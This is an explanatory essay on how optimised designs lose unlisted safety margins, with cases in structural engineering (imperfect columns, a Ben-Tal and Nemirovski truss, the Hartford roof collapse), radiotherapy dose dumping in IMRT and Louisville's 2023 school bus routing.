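The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out in 1945 how much strength an imperfection costs. For a structure that loses strength as it buckles, and that can buckle equally well to either side, his law is:

greatest load = buckling load of the perfect structure × (1 − S θ₀^(2/3))

Here θ₀ is the size of the imperfection, such as a small tilt, and S is a number that depends on the design. Because the power is less than one, even tiny flaws reduce strength disproportionately, and the loss shrinks more slowly than the flaw does. To cut the loss of strength to a quarter, a workshop has to make the part eight times as accurate.

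Kouhia and colleagues study a simpler structure, a square column that is fixed at its base and free at the top, with a weight pressing down on it. Their model treats the column as a rigid bar standing on a spring, which resists strongly at first and then gives way as yielding steel does. The designer chooses the column's width b and the strength of its steel σ, and has two constraints for a design load P:

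- The steel must not crush: σb² ≥ P.
- A perfectly straight column must not buckle: Eb⁴ / 4L² ≥ P, where L is the length and E is the stiffness of steel.

A search for the lightest column makes it as narrow as the buckling constraint allows. If the designer then picks the weakest steel that will not crush, the column reaches its buckling and crushing limits at exactly the design load. Kouhia and colleagues call this approach "naive" because it checks buckling only for a perfectly shaped column. They measure cost as the steel's strength multiplied by its volume. By that measure, some wider columns of weaker steel cost the same, so a search for the lowest cost would not have to choose the narrowest column.

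Now let the column lean slightly before anyone loads it. If we ignore the effect of the compressive force on the column's bending strength, the load it can hold at a lean of θ is:

load ÷ design load = (ξ/4) × tanh[(4/ξ)(θ − θ₀)] ÷ sin θ

In this formula ξ is width divided by length, θ₀ is the lean before loading, and both angles are in radians. The function tanh rises steadily at first and then levels off, like the resistance of the spring. As the column leans further, the load it can hold rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is the most it can ever carry. The formula gives these peaks, as a share of the design load:

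| Lean before loading | Length 10 times the width | Length 20 times the width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 mm per metre | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 1 mm per metre | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 5 mm per metre | 0.67 | 0.55 |

A lean of one millimetre per metre (0.001 radians) would be hard to see, but it reduces the slimmer column's strength by a fifth. A lean of five millimetres per metre, which Kouhia and colleagues use in one of their examples, reduces it by almost half.

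The slimmer column loses strength because its steel yields just as it starts to buckle. If the steel never yielded, a column that started with a lean of one millimetre per metre would still reach its design load, although it would have to lean by about ten degrees first. If the slimmer column keeps its dimensions but has steel twice as strong, it crushes at twice the load at which it buckles. The same lean then leaves it with 0.86 of the design load instead of 0.80, which removes about a third of the loss. A search that counted only the two constraints would find no benefit in the stronger steel.

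The column is weaker in the full model than in the table. When Kouhia and colleagues allow for the compressive force, which uses up some of the steel's bending strength, they calculate that even a perfectly straight column can carry only 62 percent of the design load. Steel codes, however, reduce the permitted load on slender columns to allow for crookedness, so an ordinary column designed to a code has protection that this one lacks. The danger is likely to be greater for unusual shapes, because engineers have less experience of how imperfections affect them.

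Optimisation does not always make a structure more sensitive to imperfections. In *Stability and Optimization of Structures*, Ohsaki and Ikeda (2007) warn that optimised structures "often" become more sensitive, and call it ironic that attempts to improve performance produce dangerous structures. But they also present an optimised dome of steel bars that was less sensitive than an unoptimised one. Thompson and Hunt identified a tendency, so engineers have to check whether it applies to each design.

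### Loads that nobody listed

A structure with exactly the right shape can also meet a load that the engineer did not list. *Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1997) gives a small example with six joints, two of them fixed to a support. The search divides a fixed volume of steel among possible bars to minimise compliance, a measure of how much the structure gives under load, for a single set of forces. The best design has a compliance of 16.000. One of its joints is held only by a single horizontal bar, and the listed force on that joint is also horizontal. Even a slight push on that joint in any other direction makes the compliance infinite.

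A bar in a truss resists only stretching and squashing along its length. If a horizontal bar has stiffness k, a horizontal force F moves the joint by F/k, and the compliance is F²/k. Against a vertical force the bar's stiffness is zero, so no amount of movement will balance the force. The equations then have no solution, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski define the compliance as infinite. A real bar would swing round its other joint until it lined up with the force or hit something. A welded joint would resist a little, but someone standing underneath could still be hurt in either case.

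The search left the joint like this because a brace would have worsened the score without improving anything the search measured. Moving a tenth of the bar's steel into a brace would have made the bar stretch about 11 percent more under the listed force. The television bracket lost its diagonal because of the same gap in what was measured. A similar gap underlies the unproven claim that a reverse load would have splintered General Motors' seat bracket.

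Engineers usually deal with the problem by listing more loads. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski say that a typical search uses three to five, and object that this relies on the engineer's ability to "guess right". Adding a load protects the structure against that load and similar ones, but the search still removes any material that isn't needed to carry the listed loads. An alternative is to require some stiffness against every small force at the loaded joints, which made the structures in their examples only slightly less efficient.

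### Spare load paths

In a simple cantilever, a structure fixed at one end and free at the other, two equal bars run from a wall to a single joint, one sloping down at 45 degrees and the other sloping up at the same angle. A weight hangs from the joint. If either bar breaks, the other swings round and the weight drops, because each bar can resist only along its own length. A third bar, running level from the wall to the joint, could prevent this, because any two of the three can hold the weight if they are thick enough. But while both sloping bars are intact, the joint moves straight down and the level bar carries no force. A search for the lowest compliance under this weight would therefore give the level bar no steel. It would also not account for the spare strength the sloping bars need, since after one breaks the other would have to carry twice its usual force.

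This cantilever can collapse even though its load never changes and its shape is perfect. Whiteside and colleagues explain that reducing material inherently reduces redundancy. In an efficient truss, every bar is there because the others cannot do its job with as little material. When one breaks, the remaining bars must carry its force, but they may be in the wrong place or already at their limits. If they fail in turn, the result is a progressive collapse.

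Testing how a structure copes with damage takes far more work than testing it intact. A truss with 20 bars can lose one bar in 20 ways and two in 190 ways, and in principle the evaluator has to analyse each damaged version of every candidate. Each analysis is also harder, because when a bar snaps, the structure swings before it settles, and the swing can overload parts that could have held the load at rest. Compliance is calculated for a structure at rest, so it doesn't include the swing. Whiteside and colleagues report that design guidelines recommend a dynamic analysis for sudden damage, but that optimisation tools, including those meant to produce fail-safe designs, often omit it.

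Building codes have required some form of redundancy since collapses such as that of Ronan Point, a London tower block, in 1968. Engineers usually provide it by tying members together, strengthening the few whose failure would bring down the rest, or adding alternative load paths. An automated search will meet these requirements if an engineer includes them as constraints, but if she only checks for them afterwards, the lightest design may fail the check completely.

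### Highly optimised tolerance

*Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) gives a general account of designs that resist the shocks they were built for but fail badly under others. Its model is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each empty or holding one tree. A spark lands on one square, and some squares are more likely to be hit than others. If the spark hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees after a spark.

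A dense forest planted at random gives a poor yield, because most of the trees connect into one large patch that burns together. With well-placed firebreaks, a dense forest can have a yield above 0.9. The best layout has many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, calculate this layout exactly for a continuous version of the forest. If p is the chance of a spark at some place and s is the size of the patch there, the expected loss grows with p × s, while the cost of firebreaks per hectare falls as 1/√s. Balancing the two gives:

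best patch size = constant × p^(−2/3)

Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, patches should be 100 times as large. This is sensible as long as the forester's map of sparks is correct. If the weather changes and sparks start to land in the quiet region, each one burns 100 times as much forest as a spark in the busy region. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire through to the next patch, whereas one extra tree in a randomly planted forest makes almost no difference.

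Carlson and Doyle's explanation fits the truss with the dangling joint. The steel is like the firebreaks, and the list of loads is like the map of sparks. Leaving a load off the list is equivalent to giving it a probability of zero. The formula puts no firebreaks where p is zero, and the search likewise put in no steel to resist loads in the unlisted direction.

The theory is weaker as evidence about real structures. Carlson and Doyle write that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". They point to similar behaviour in power grids, computer networks and motorways but do not measure it. They also concede that it can be difficult to tell how much of a system's behaviour comes from design.

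Most criticism of the theory concerns its predictions about the sizes of disasters. Newman and colleagues' exact solution implies that fires at least 100 times as large should be 1,000 times rarer, but in real forests they are only about ten times rarer. In a rival explanation, self-organised criticality, a system drifts into a state where large failures happen without anyone having optimised it. According to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), the two theories differ mainly in how they explain large, possibly catastrophic events. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) drops the assumption that one engineer designs the whole system and instead models many self-interested players who each optimise their own part.

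None of this affects the narrower claim that matters for structures, that a design fitted closely to one set of dangers can be very sensitive to others. Carlson and Doyle themselves call the pattern in disaster sizes the least important of their theory's four features.

A more serious criticism is that the theory assumes an unusual designer, one who cares only about the average yield. Newman and colleagues show that maximising this average allows occasional ruinous fires even if the map of sparks is right and every firebreak is perfect. A forester who dislikes large losses would choose smaller patches where sparks are rare, and in their simulation this lowered the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.888. If this criticism is right, the fragility comes mainly from the choice to maximise an average, which treats one huge fire as no worse than many small ones with the same total loss.

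### The unplanned reserve in ordinary buildings

Most steel buildings have much more steel than their loads require. Moynihan and Allwood (2014), in *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, measured this in 23 British designs. They divided the performance each beam needed by the maximum the design code allowed, so a beam with a utilisation of 1 has no slack under the code. The average over 10,130 beams was 0.40, or 0.54 when weighted by mass. Columns averaged 0.49. The one exception was an office whose beams averaged 0.90.

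Engineers design the most heavily loaded beam on a floor and repeat its size elsewhere, which makes ordering and assembly cheaper. Hardly anyone had planned the resulting reserve as protection. Allwood told *Better building through design* (2014) that it costs less to specify too much steel because "materials are cheap and structural design time is expensive". He said in Construction Management that engineers do not usually optimise a structure fully because it would take too long. Automated search largely removes that obstacle, since it can size thousands of beams separately at little extra cost.

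Some evidence suggests that optimisation is already using up the reserve. *Regularity and optimisation practice in steel structural frames in real design cases* (Dunant, Drewniok and colleagues, 2019) found that 36 percent of the steel in its sample was unused, and that designs made with software wasted significantly less. This is a correlation, and the projects that used software may have differed in other ways.

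*Reserve capacity and vertical extension potential in steel framed buildings* (Gillott, Davison and Densley Tingley, 2025) used a computer to design the columns of 11,252 hypothetical office frames under various assumptions. The lightest columns that met the current European code could carry an average of 10 percent more load. When the designs followed the practice of cautious engineers, who leave out optional reductions in load or stop at 80 percent of the permitted stress, this reserve was more than 30 percent. Full optimisation would therefore remove about two-thirds of that reserve.

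It is harder to say whether anyone would be less safe. Moynihan and Allwood argue that the surplus "does not enhance safety", and they propose that clients and standards bodies set minimum utilisation targets, with an average of 0.70 to 0.90 as a practical range. They have a strong case, because a beam at a utilisation of 1 still has the code's own safety margins. The European code multiplies permanent loads by 1.35 and loads from people and furniture by 1.5 before the check begins. The assumed loads are also high. According to surveys that Gillott and colleagues cite, engineers designed floors for an average of 4.63 kilonewtons per square metre, while the floors that researchers measured carried an average of 0.63.

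But these margins cover the dangers that the code's writers had in mind. The unplanned reserve can also protect against mistakes. A beam at 0.54 can take about 85 percent more than its design load before it reaches the code's limit, while a beam at 0.90 can take only 11 percent more. Suppose the true load is 20 percent higher than the engineer thinks. The first beam is then really at 0.65, which is still within the limit, so the mistake may go unnoticed. The second is at 1.08 and has started to use up the margin that the code provided for other dangers.

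How often the reserve would help depends on where it is. Moynihan and Allwood found that the beams with the highest utilisation were mostly near the middle of buildings, where beams tend to be large, and those with the lowest were around the edges. Even with an average of 0.54, a few beams can have almost no slack, and these may be the ones that matter most in an overload. Spare steel in a short beam at the edge of a roof does not help a main beam in the middle unless the structure can pass the load across. A search that removed only spare steel and left the critical beams alone might do little harm. But if it brought every beam to the same limit, a general underestimate of the load would put them all at risk together, much as the optimised column reached both its limits at once. The studies of utilisation did not track which buildings failed, so they cannot show how often the reserve would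 help.

### What the record of failures contains

Investigators traced none of the structural failures described in the works cited here to an automated search. Such failures may still have happened, because investigators can identify the member that buckled without recording whether a person or a program chose its size. Whiteside and colleagues cite a proposal for a database of disproportionate collapses, so that engineers could learn from them systematically. For now, the column, truss and cantilever examples show what a search can choose in a calculation, while the evidence from real buildings comes from structures that people designed.

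Bushnell's examples show how thin structures fail when engineers misjudge buckling. In 1956 a large pressure vessel, 15 metres across, failed when its curved bottom end buckled. In 1972 a 38-metre steel water tower in Belgium collapsed while workers were filling it for the first time, after the cone-shaped part of its tank buckled where the water was deepest. In January 1980 an earthquake in Livermore, California, buckled more than 100 full tanks at one winery, because the sideways movement of the wine compressed the bottom of the walls. A rocket's payload cover buckled near a joint during a test because the joint had shifted the path of the load slightly inwards, squeezing a narrow band of the wall. Bushnell does not suggest that an automated search had designed any of these structures.

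The best-known case is the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut, which collapsed under snow early on 18 January 1978. About 5,000 basketball fans had left a few hours earlier, and nobody was hurt. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) describes how the engineers gave the 91 by 110 metre roof an unusual design to save money. The engineers chose the design themselves and used a computer to check that it was safe.

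Lev Zetlin Associates, the firm that investigated for the city, found that some outer members in the top layer were overloaded by 852 percent and others by 213 percent. The design called for a brace every 4.57 metres along the outer members, but the finished roof had one only every 9.14 metres. Doubling the unsupported length of a slender bar cuts its buckling load to about a quarter. The engineers had also underestimated the roof's own weight by 20 percent. On the night it fell, the roof was carrying 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, about half the 140 it should have been able to hold.

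A second firm also blamed gross design errors but thought that twisting of the compressed members had started the collapse. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a faulty weld at the scoreboard. The roof's designers disputed the Zetlin report.

The computer model was part of the problem because it included only the main members and applied the roof's weight only at the main joints. A case study by the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2020) likewise reports that this simplified model failed to detect weaknesses in parts of the frame. According to the Zetlin report, a fuller model would have revealed the instability. A search that used the simplified model to evaluate designs would not have penalised the same flaw, and could have found thousands of roofs that shared it.

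Hartford also shows the limits of spare steel. A reserve of the size that Moynihan and Allwood measured could have absorbed a 20 percent error in the weight, but not an overload of 852 percent. Better use of the evidence might have prevented the collapse. Before the roof deck went on, workers measured twice the sag predicted by the computer analysis. The engineers replied that such differences were to be expected.

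The most useful evidence about optimised structures could come from ordinary sheds and warehouses. Shoemaker (1997), research director of the Metal Building Manufacturers Association, writes in an article for the American steel industry that the association's members use computers to fit each frame to its specified loads. They make beams deeper where the bending is greatest and thinner elsewhere. Builders who use standard beams must round up to the next available size, which leaves some spare capacity. At the time, metal buildings made up nearly 70 percent of new low-rise, non-residential construction under 150,000 square feet in the United States.

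Shoemaker says that these buildings are extremely redundant, because their frames and roof members are continuous and can pass loads along. He reports that in past disasters, similar-looking buildings suffered more damage when their makers had not designed the parts to work together. He was speaking for the manufacturers, and he compared their buildings with badly coordinated ones, not heavier ones. He acknowledges that an owner who adds substantial new loads may have to modify the building, and that his association was studying how to improve performance under abnormal snow. A comparison of metal buildings and standard-beam buildings of the same age, under the same record snowfall, would show whether the steel that optimisation removed had been protecting people.

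## How did radiotherapy planning send dose into unprotected tissue?

Harm from automated search can be observed more closely in radiotherapy than in buildings, because software chooses the treatment plan and hospitals record how the patient fares. Radiotherapy kills cancer cells with beams of radiation, usually X-rays, which also damage the healthy tissue they cross. In the mid-1990s hospitals began to use intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), in which a machine aims beams from several directions and varies the strength across each one so that the high dose fits closely around the tumour. Older techniques gave a higher dose to more of the normal tissue, according to *Can Intensity-Modulated-Radiotherapy Reduce Toxicity in Head and Neck Squamous Cell Carcinoma?* (van der Veen and Nuyts, 2017).

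Intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT) spares the organs that clinicians list for protection, but its beams must still pass through tissue to reach the tumour. In many patients they have passed through unlisted tissue, and researchers have linked the extra dose there to nausea, hair loss and exhaustion.

### Inverse planning

With older techniques, a planner chose the beams and then checked what dose they gave. In inverse planning, the planner specifies the dose and software searches for beams that come close to it. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Radiation Treatment Planning with Dose Constraints* (Fu, Ungun and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. A scan produces a three-dimensional image of the patient, made up of small blocks called voxels. Clinicians outline the target, which is the tumour and a margin around it, and the organs they want to protect, such as the spinal cord and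 the parotid glands, which make saliva. They set a dose for the target, a limit for each organ, and penalties for missing the target dose or exceeding a limit. Dose is the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, measured in gray (Gy).

The software divides every beam into narrow beamlets. The dose to voxel i is the sum of what all the beamlets deliver there:

dᵢ = Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + … + Aᵢₙxₙ

Here x is the strength of a beamlet, and A is the dose that one unit of it gives the voxel. The search then looks for the strengths that minimise an objective F. A common choice, which *Towards Robust Adaptive Radiation Therapy Strategies* (2016) uses, is a weighted sum of squared deviations:

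F = w₁ × [sum of (dᵢ − p₁)² over structure 1] + w₂ × [sum of (dᵢ − p₂)² over structure 2] + …

Each structure has a prescribed dose p and a weight w. Each voxel's deviation from p is squared, so a voxel that is 10 Gy off adds 100 times as much to the penalty as one that is 1 Gy off. For organs, planners usually count only the dose above the limit. They can also add constraints, for example that no more than a third of an organ may receive over 12 Gy.

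If a voxel belongs to no structure, its dose is an omitted variable. The dose does not appear in the objective function F, so it can rise from 5 Gy to 50 Gy without changing the score.

Suppose a throat tumour needs 60 Gy and only two beams can reach it. One crosses a parotid gland and the other crosses the back of the head. Each gives the tissue on its way half the dose it gives the tumour, so the doses to the gland and to the back of the head always add up to 30 Gy. The planner penalises any dose at all to the gland. The best plan then depends on how she deals with the back of the head:

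| Penalty for the back of the head | Dose to the gland | Dose to the back of the head |
|---|---|---|
| None, because nobody outlined it | 0 Gy | 30 Gy |
| Only for dose above 30 Gy | 0 Gy | 30 Gy |
| For any dose, at a third of the gland's weight | 7.5 Gy | 22.5 Gy |
| For any dose, at the gland's weight | 15 Gy | 15 Gy |

Without a penalty for dose to ordinary tissue, the search sends the whole treatment through the back of the head and gets a perfect score. Adding a limit of 30 Gy does not change the result, although the planner might think it protects the tissue. Sathiya Narayanan, Vaitheeswaran and colleagues (2012) used such a limit in *An experimental investigation on the effect of beam angle optimization*, penalising dose to ordinary tissue only above 30 Gy. They gave this penalty a priority of 20, compared with 60 for the parotid glands and 300 for underdosing the target.

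In *The Potential for Dose Dumping in Normal Tissues with IMRT*, Reddy, Mazur and colleagues (2008) reviewed 265 real plans for 55 patients with prostate, cervical, or head and neck cancer and found the same behaviour. They defined dose dumping as normal tissue receiving more than 85 percent of the dose prescribed for the tumour. In 17 pelvic cases, the dose at the shallow depth where a beam is strongest was between 85 and 129 percent of the prescribed dose. When they outlined only part of the rectum, the rest received more dose than the outlined part. Stopping the search earlier reduced the dumping, as one would expect if each further round shifts a little more dose to places where the search does not penalise it.

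They also found that a careless target outline could cause dumping. If the target in a head and neck plan stuck out into the air by even a few millimetres, the dose along the beam's path rose to 220 percent with five beams and 170 percent with seven. Air absorbs very little radiation, so the search probably kept turning up the beams to treat the part of the target that was in the air.

### Nausea, headaches and hair loss

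The most direct evidence of harm to patients comes from the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. Rosenthal, Chambers and colleagues reviewed 160 patients with cancer of the oropharynx, the part of the throat behind the mouth, in *Beam Path Toxicities to Non-Target Structures During Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy* (2008). They analysed the dose to the lips, inner ear, brainstem, back of the scalp and parts of the lower jaw in detail for 60 patients, and also compared the IMRT plan with a conventional one for 15. Doses to every clinically important structure differed significantly between the two kinds of plan.

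Of the patients who had IMRT, 30 percent had headaches and 40 percent lost hair at the back of the scalp. Among those who had it without chemotherapy, 76 percent had nausea and 38 percent vomited. With the chemotherapy drug cisplatin, which itself causes nausea, the figures were 99 and 68 percent. Rosenthal and colleagues also looked for the doses above which side effects became more common:

- nausea and vomiting: a mean dose of more than 36 Gy to the brainstem
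- hair loss: more than 30 Gy to the back of the scalp
- sores at the front of the mouth: more than 34 Gy to the front of the jaw

They concluded that reducing the dose to specified structures means that other structures along the beam's path receive more, which may cause side effects that were uncommon with earlier methods.

This study was retrospective, so it relied on what staff had recorded at the time, and patients were not randomly assigned to treatments. It shows that patients suffered these side effects, but not how many would have avoided them with a conventional plan. The researchers found each threshold by trying many possible cut-offs and keeping the one that best separated patients with a side effect from those without. The optimiser's curse applies to this search too, so the thresholds would probably separate a new group of patients less well. Rosenthal and colleagues call this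 part of their analysis exploratory.

A later study from the same hospital supports the link with nausea. In *Beam path toxicity in candidate organs-at-risk*, Kocak-Uzel, Gunn and colleagues (2014) studied 130 patients, outlining brain structures that might trigger vomiting. Among those who had IMRT without chemotherapy, nausea and vomiting rose with the dose to several of these structures, including the brainstem.

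*A Unique Complication Associated with Concurrent Chemoradiation* (Cahlon, Shaha and Lee, 2008) describes a 74-year-old woman with a large tongue tumour. Her clinicians reviewed her radiotherapy plan, which met the standard limits for every critical structure, but they had not outlined her lips as tissue to avoid. In the sixth week she came to the clinic with deep, bleeding ulcers around her lips and had to stop treatment for nine days. A conventional plan would have kept her lips completely outside the beams. Her chemotherapy may have contributed to the ulcers, since one of the drugs is known to cause mouth sores. The ulcers healed, and the hospital now often outlines the lips in such cases.

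All radiotherapy has side effects that clinicians knowingly accept, so the harm in these cases was unintended only if nobody knew that the plan was replacing a dry mouth with nausea or sore lips. A planner who has read Rosenthal's study and still leaves the brainstem unprotected may be making a deliberate trade-off.

### The nerves that serve the arm

The brachial plexus is a bundle of nerves that runs from the neck to the arm, and damage to it can cause pain, numbness or weakness. In *Intensity-modulated radiotherapy increases dose to the brachial plexus compared with conventional radiotherapy*, Chen, Hall and colleagues (2011) outlined the plexus on the scans of 10 patients whose IMRT plans had no dose limit for it. They then made a conventional plan for each patient. On average, 18 millilitres of the plexus received at least 50 Gy with IMRT, compared with 11 millilitres with the conventional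 plan. The highest dose at any point averaged 68.9 Gy with IMRT and 66.1 Gy with the conventional plan.

Each patient served as their own comparison, so the higher dose must come from the plans, not from differences between patients. But Chen and colleagues measured only dose, and studies of injury have had conflicting results on how much such doses matter. *Brachial plexus dose tolerance in head and neck cancer patients* (2015) followed 68 patients who had IMRT for at least two years. Half of them had a maximum dose above about 73 Gy, yet none developed a plexus injury. *Radiation induced brachial plexopathy in head and neck cancer patients* (2024) reports injuries in 6.67 percent of patients after a median of 17.9 months. There is good evidence that the plans delivered extra dose, but how many people it has injured is unknown.

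### Outlining the forgotten tissue

The usual fix is to outline the unprotected tissue, which need not be an organ, and give it a limit so that dose there counts in the score. Reddy and colleagues brought the dumped dose down to 85 percent in 12 of their 17 pelvic cases by drawing "phantom structures", and in the other five by changing the beam angles or the limits. *Speedup of lexicographic optimization by superiorization and its applications to cancer radiotherapy* (2016) also adds artificial structures to reduce dose in areas outside the listed organs.

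Protecting the newly exposed tissue can move the dose again. In the two-beam example, protecting the back of the head puts dose back into the gland, because the total dose is fixed. Real plans have many more beamlets, so the search can spread the dose thinly over a large region. This helps if side effects appear only above a threshold dose, but the new region may not be less sensitive than the old one.

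Khattar, Kumar and Navitha (2022), in *Delineation of Oral Mucosa as a Pseudo-Organ-at-Risk*, show how researchers can test a repair. They took previously used plans, outlined the lining of the mouth and part of the jaw outside the target, limited the mean dose there to 30 Gy, and ran the planning again. Their abstract and tables disagree about the number of patients and the doses, so the size of the improvement is unclear. They checked whether the dose had moved into the target or the other listed organs and found it within limits, but this check could not have detected a shift into tissue that was still unlisted. Researchers would have to compare the old and new dose in every voxel of the scan to find one.

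A new limit can also take dose away from the tumour. Mutter, Lok and colleagues (2013), in *Constraining the brachial plexus does not compromise regional control in oropharyngeal carcinoma*, reviewed 324 plans, 42 of them for patients with visible cancer in a lymph node less than a centimetre from the plexus. The 66 Gy maximum for the nerves of the plexus took priority over fully treating the nearby target. They concluded that this did not make the cancer more likely to return in the neck.

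The best test of the repair is DARS, a randomised trial that measured outcomes in patients instead of comparing plans. Nutting, Finneran and Roe (2023), in *Dysphagia-optimised intensity-modulated radiotherapy versus standard intensity-modulated radiotherapy*, report that it compared ordinary IMRT with IMRT that also protected the muscles used in swallowing. *Dysphagia optimised intensity modulated radiotherapy* explains that the mean dose to the part of these muscles outside the high-dose target could not exceed 50 Gy, and that patients did not know which plan they had. The Institute of Cancer Research's *Trial results support 'new gold standard' for head and neck cancer radiotherapy* says that 112 people took part and that those with the extra limit reported better swallowing. esanum's *The DARS study* adds that the gain after one year was statistically significant after adjustment, but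 smaller than the researchers had decided in advance would matter clinically. The added limit therefore seems to have helped patients, but perhaps only modestly.

### Dry mouth and fatigue

This does not mean that patients would be better off with the older technique. *Parotid-sparing intensity modulated versus conventional radiotherapy in head and neck cancer (PARSPORT)* (Nutting, Morden and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial that randomly assigned 94 British patients to conventional radiotherapy or to IMRT that protected a parotid gland. The gland on the side away from the tumour received a mean dose of 61.0 Gy with conventional treatment and 25.4 Gy with IMRT.

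| Moderate or worse side effect | Conventional | IMRT |
|---|---|---|
| Dry mouth after 12 months | 74 percent | 38 percent |
| Dry mouth after 24 months | 83 percent | 29 percent |
| Fatigue during treatment and the next 8 weeks | 41 percent | 74 percent |

Nutting and colleagues had not expected the extra fatigue. They checked the doses in some of the patients and found that the posterior fossa, the space at the back of the skull that holds the cerebellum and brainstem, had received 20 to 30 Gy with IMRT, compared with about 6 Gy with conventional treatment. A catch-all limit of 30 Gy would have allowed these doses without worsening the score.

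Gulliford, Miah and colleagues, in *Dosimetric explanations of fatigue in head and neck radiotherapy* (2012), went back to the scans of 67 PARSPORT patients and outlined eight brain structures. The 42 patients with at least moderate fatigue had received higher doses to the posterior fossa, brainstem and cerebellum than the other 25. But patients in the IMRT group had both more fatigue and more dose to the brain, so something else about IMRT could explain the fatigue. A study by Ferris and colleagues avoids this problem because all 124 patients had IMRT. Twomey, Culos-Reed and colleagues (2017), in *Fatigue following head and neck cancer radiotherapy*, report that fatigue in that study rose with the maximum dose to the brainstem, which was typically about 30 Gy. They note that the whole brainstem can receive 54 Gy with limited risk of severe or permanent damage. A plan can therefore meet a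 limit meant to prevent such damage and still cause fatigue.

For every 100 patients, IMRT left about 35 fewer with a dry mouth at one year, but about 33 more had at least moderate fatigue during and shortly after treatment. Dry mouth is the worse harm because it makes speaking and swallowing harder, speeds up tooth decay and can last for years, while the fatigue may be temporary. PARSPORT did not record fatigue later on, but *Multidimensional fatigue and its impact on work productivity* (2025) studied throat cancer survivors an average of six years after treatment and found no significant correlation between long-term fatigue and dose to the brain structures. On this evidence, IMRT was a net benefit, and protecting the brain as well might have increased that benefit.

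Some of the hair loss that Rosenthal and colleagues saw would probably have happened with conventional treatment too. In PARSPORT, about 85 percent of IMRT patients lost at least some hair, but so did 68 percent of those treated conventionally, and the difference in moderate or worse hair loss was not significant.

Patients and doctors in the trial knew which treatment each person had, which could have influenced reports of dryness and fatigue. The trial was also too small to detect small differences in survival or tumour control. Cancer returned in or near the treated area in 12 IMRT patients and 7 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *A systematic review of salivary gland hypofunction and/or xerostomia* (2025) describes a second randomised trial, with 59 patients, in which none of the IMRT patients had a moderately dry mouth after two years, compared with 27.7 percent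 of the others. The reviewers had some concerns about bias in that trial.

### Unlisted tissue in planning rules and automated systems

Planners now list far more tissue for protection than they once did. A clinician told Applied Radiation Oncology's *Technology Trends* that her team protected only a few structures when it began IMRT in 1997 but later protected 30. But these lists still have gaps. Khattar and colleagues wrote in 2022 that clinicians do not routinely outline the lining of the mouth, and *Lumbosacral plexus an unattended organ at risk in irradiation of pelvic malignancies* makes the same point about the nerves that serve the leg.

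A rule can instead cover all tissue outside the target, whether or not it is listed. *Planning quality and delivery efficiency of sMLC delivered IMRT treatment* (2004) tested plans against the rules of an American trial, which allowed no more than 1 percent or 1 cubic centimetre of such tissue to receive over 72.6 Gy. One plan exceeded that dose in 43 cubic centimetres and still passed, because this was only 0.5 percent of the tissue. According to the paper, the plan may be clinically unacceptable. The rule also does not limit doses of 30 to 36 Gy, at which Rosenthal and colleagues found hair loss and nausea.

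Adding the rest of the body to the objective protects it more broadly. Fu and colleagues treat ordinary tissue as one more structure and penalise any dose to it, and *Efficient Radiation Treatment Planning based on Voxel Importance* (2024) also includes a group for generic body tissue. The protection depends on the weight of the penalty, as the two-beam example shows, and a single weight for the whole body treats the brainstem the same as a neck muscle.

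Automated planning still requires a good list of organs to protect. *Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer* (2025) presents a system whose objective has terms for the target and for each listed organ. The objective includes the rest of the body only if someone lists it as an organ.

Outlines matter even more in adaptive radiotherapy, because staff revise the plan during treatment and could draw an outline wrongly each time. *Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training* (2026) describes a case where staff outlined the target wrongly and exposed part of the liver to the tumour's full dose, 10 Gy per session. They noticed the error partway through treatment. That part of the liver was not close to the real target, so they did not need to do anything more to reduce its dose in later sessions.

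## What went wrong when Louisville's school buses were routed for efficiency?

A search for efficiency can remove spare time from a schedule, just as it can remove spare steel from a structure. In Louisville, Kentucky, a search for a school bus plan that needed fewer drivers produced a schedule with little room for delays. On the first day of school in 2023, the last child got home at about 10 p.m.

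Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that covers Louisville, had about 96,000 students and too few bus drivers. *A District's Bus 'Disaster' Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage* (Blad, 2023) reports that the district had enough drivers for about 950 routes ten years earlier but only 550 in 2023, when it had some 67,000 children to carry. A route is one bus's full day of work, made up of several runs that each take one group of children to school or home.

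In June 2021 the district hired AlphaRoute, a Massachusetts company, to work out new start times and bus routes together. If one school starts at 7:40, another at 8:40 and a third at 9:40, a single bus can serve all three. *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, a district-commissioned audit by Prismatic Services that became public in March 2024, gives the fullest account of what followed. The district ended the 2022–23 school year with 731 routes, and AlphaRoute's plan for the next year used 567 buses.

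*Software Linked to Bus Route Disaster at Louisville Schools* (Government Technology, 2023) reports that AlphaRoute told the district it had not used artificial intelligence for these routes. The routes were still a product of search-based design, because the company had promised to "optimize for the chosen objectives" within the district's constraints.

### The first day of school

On 9 August 2023, many parents called the police about missing children. One mother, whose five-year-old was starting kindergarten, told Louisville Public Media (2023) that it was probably the scariest day of her life. *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids* (Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner, 2023) reports that buses never picked up some children in the morning. Government Technology adds that some had to walk half a mile along a road without sidewalks to catch a bus at 6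 a.m. for a 100-minute ride. One principal told Prismatic Services that a bus had left 40 children half a mile from their daycare centre.

The district then cancelled classes for six school days. Elementary and middle schools reopened on 18 August and high schools on 21 August. Together, the 96,000 students missed more than half a million days of schooling, before subtracting any days the district made up later.

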